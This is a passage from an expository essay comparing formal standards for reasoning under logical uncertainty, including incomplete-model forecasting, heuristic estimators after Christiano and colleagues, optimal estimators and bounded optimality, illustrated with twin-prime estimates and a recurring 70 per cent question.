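The proof uses a market with gamblers who specialise in particular models. If a forecast lies outside a model's convex set, some bet is fair at the forecast's prices but profitable on average under every distribution in the set. For a model that puts the probability of rain between 0.6 and 0.8, the gambler buys when the forecast is below 0.6 and sells when it is above 0.8. The forecaster chooses each forecast so that the gamblers together make no profit. This bounds every gambler's winnings, as in logical induction.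 The forecasts therefore cannot stay away from a correct model, because a gambler specialising in that model would then have unbounded winnings.

On the 70 per cent question, the result depends on what the forecaster sees. If it sees only yeses and noes from randomly chosen secrets, the model that gives each answer a 0.7 chance of being yes is correct, and the forecasts converge to 0.7. If it sees the published output before each answer, that model is false because the output determines the answer, so the theorem guarantees nothing about 0.7. If the set of models also contains the one that reverses the function, the forecasts must approach certainty about the right answer. In this theory, a fact counts as uncertain only if the observations do not determine it, however long it would take to work out.

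The theorem puts no limit on computing time, and a countable set may contain models that no program can compute. Wald's theorem on selection rules also needed only a countable set, and in both cases someone has to choose the set. Kosoy notes that a forecaster always takes more computation than the models it learns from, so a computable version of the theorem would again need a forecaster with more computing power than the models in its class.

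### Estimates judged by the arguments behind them

Mathematicians often estimate quantities whose values nobody can prove. A number chosen at random up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, about N/(ln N)² of the numbers up to N would begin a pair of twin primes, or about 5,200 up to a million. Correcting for the fact that x + 2 is odd whenever x is an odd prime, and for similar facts about divisibility by 3, 5 and so on, raises the estimate to about 6,900. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) seek a general theory of this kind of reasoning, starting from the rule that two quantities count as independent until somebody points out a connection.

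A *heuristic estimator* is an efficient program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess of its value. Christiano and colleagues list six properties it should have. It should return the right value for constants, and its estimate for a sum should be the sum of its estimates for the terms. It should respect proofs, ignore irrelevant arguments, and give the same answer if someone repeats or rearranges the arguments. If no argument connects two quantities, its estimate for their product should be the product of its estimates for each. Several of these properties are still informal, and in 2022 they knew of no estimator that had all six. So there is not yet a theorem that such estimators exist, as there is for logical inductors.

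One of their examples shows why the obvious candidates fail. Suppose an estimator answers with the midpoint between the highest proved lower bound and the lowest proved upper bound. Let A and B be two hidden bits. Exactly one of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, but nobody can prove which, so the estimator gives one half for each. The four estimates add up to 2 instead of 1. Presuming that A and B are independent gives one quarter for each.

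For the 70 per cent question, an argument that treats the ten hidden bits as fair and independent gives 717/1,024 at once, without a series of similar questions or a record of past answers. If somebody produces the secrets, the estimate moves to 0 or 1. Partial information can make the estimate worse. Suppose the number is 600, so the answer is yes, and somebody shows that its first binary digit is 1, so it is at least 512. Only 205 of the 512 remaining numbers are below 717, so the estimate falls from 0.70 to 0.40. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues don't require every valid argument to improve an estimate or require estimates to be calibrated.

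A logical inductor that prices these questions at 0.7 has learned the frequency from earlier questions that the deductive process has settled. Christiano and colleagues don't count that sort of evidence as a heuristic argument. For example, someone might count many twin primes and conclude that there are probably infinitely many, but the count gives no reason why there should be. The sequel, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), is also about deductive reasoning. It names a 2012 essay by the mathematician Terence Tao as perhaps the closest earlier attempt to formalise heuristic estimation.

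The two approaches also treat certainty differently. The presumption of independence gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1, since the expected number of pairs grows without limit. It would also give probability 1 to there being infinitely many prime pairs x and x + 1, until someone noticed that one of them must be even. The probability accounts for the chance of an unusual run of primes, but not for the chance that someone will find a new connection of this kind. A logical inductor's price for the twin prime conjecture can settle at 1 only if the theory proves it.

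*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. This resembles the betting version of Kosoy's definition of an optimal estimator, except that the estimator itself, rather than an outside class of traders, checks its estimates for predictable errors.

### What each standard is relative to

| Standard | What it tests estimates against | What else someone must choose | Result for the 70 per cent question |
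|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Polynomial-time traders | How many theorems appear by each day | A price near 0.7, late in a long series |
| Optimal estimators | Polynomial-time programs | The distribution of questions, the advice and the allowance for error | 0.7, averaged over questions of one size |
| Bounded inductive rationality | A set of hypotheses | The rounds in which to test them | Takes the bet instead of 60 cents, if the answers look random to the agent |
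| Incomplete models | A countable set of models | How far ahead forecasts must be reliable | 0.7 if the forecaster sees only the answers |
| Heuristic estimation | Nothing outside the estimator | The arguments and the proof system | 0.7, until an argument reveals the secrets |

The middle three standards still depend on a class but differ in what it contains. Of these, optimal estimators come closest to a probability that doesn't depend on who computes it. Suppose P₁ and P₂ are optimal for the same problem and class. Both run in polynomial time, so a trader can compute P₁ − P₂ and use it as an order against either one. Neither order can make a noticeable profit, and adding the two results shows that the average of (P₁ − P₂)² is nearly zero, so the estimators agree on almost all questions. Dawid's argument about two calibrated forecasters works the same way.

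The estimate still depends on the class. If the traders had enough time to reverse the function, 0.7 would no longer be optimal. However, the estimator stays optimal under some changes to the distribution of questions. If a fast program can recognise a particular 1% of the questions, the estimator is optimal on those alone, with an allowance for error 100 times as large. Its estimates may be bad on groups of questions that are much rarer, or that no fast program can recognise.

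Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed an older standard, *bounded optimality*, which is met by the best program in a set of programs with limited resources. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this moves the problem from the agent to its designer, who has the usually hard task of finding that program. Applying the standard also requires choosing the set of programs.

Heuristic estimation comes closest to avoiding dependence on a class, because an estimate can be right given certain arguments, regardless of who might bet against it. But it doesn't specify which arguments a reasoner should have found. A reasoner with polynomial time would look for short arguments about the hidden bits and stop at 0.7, while one with exponential time could list the secrets and take them into account. Whether a reasoner who stopped at 0.7 did enough therefore depends on how long she should have searched.
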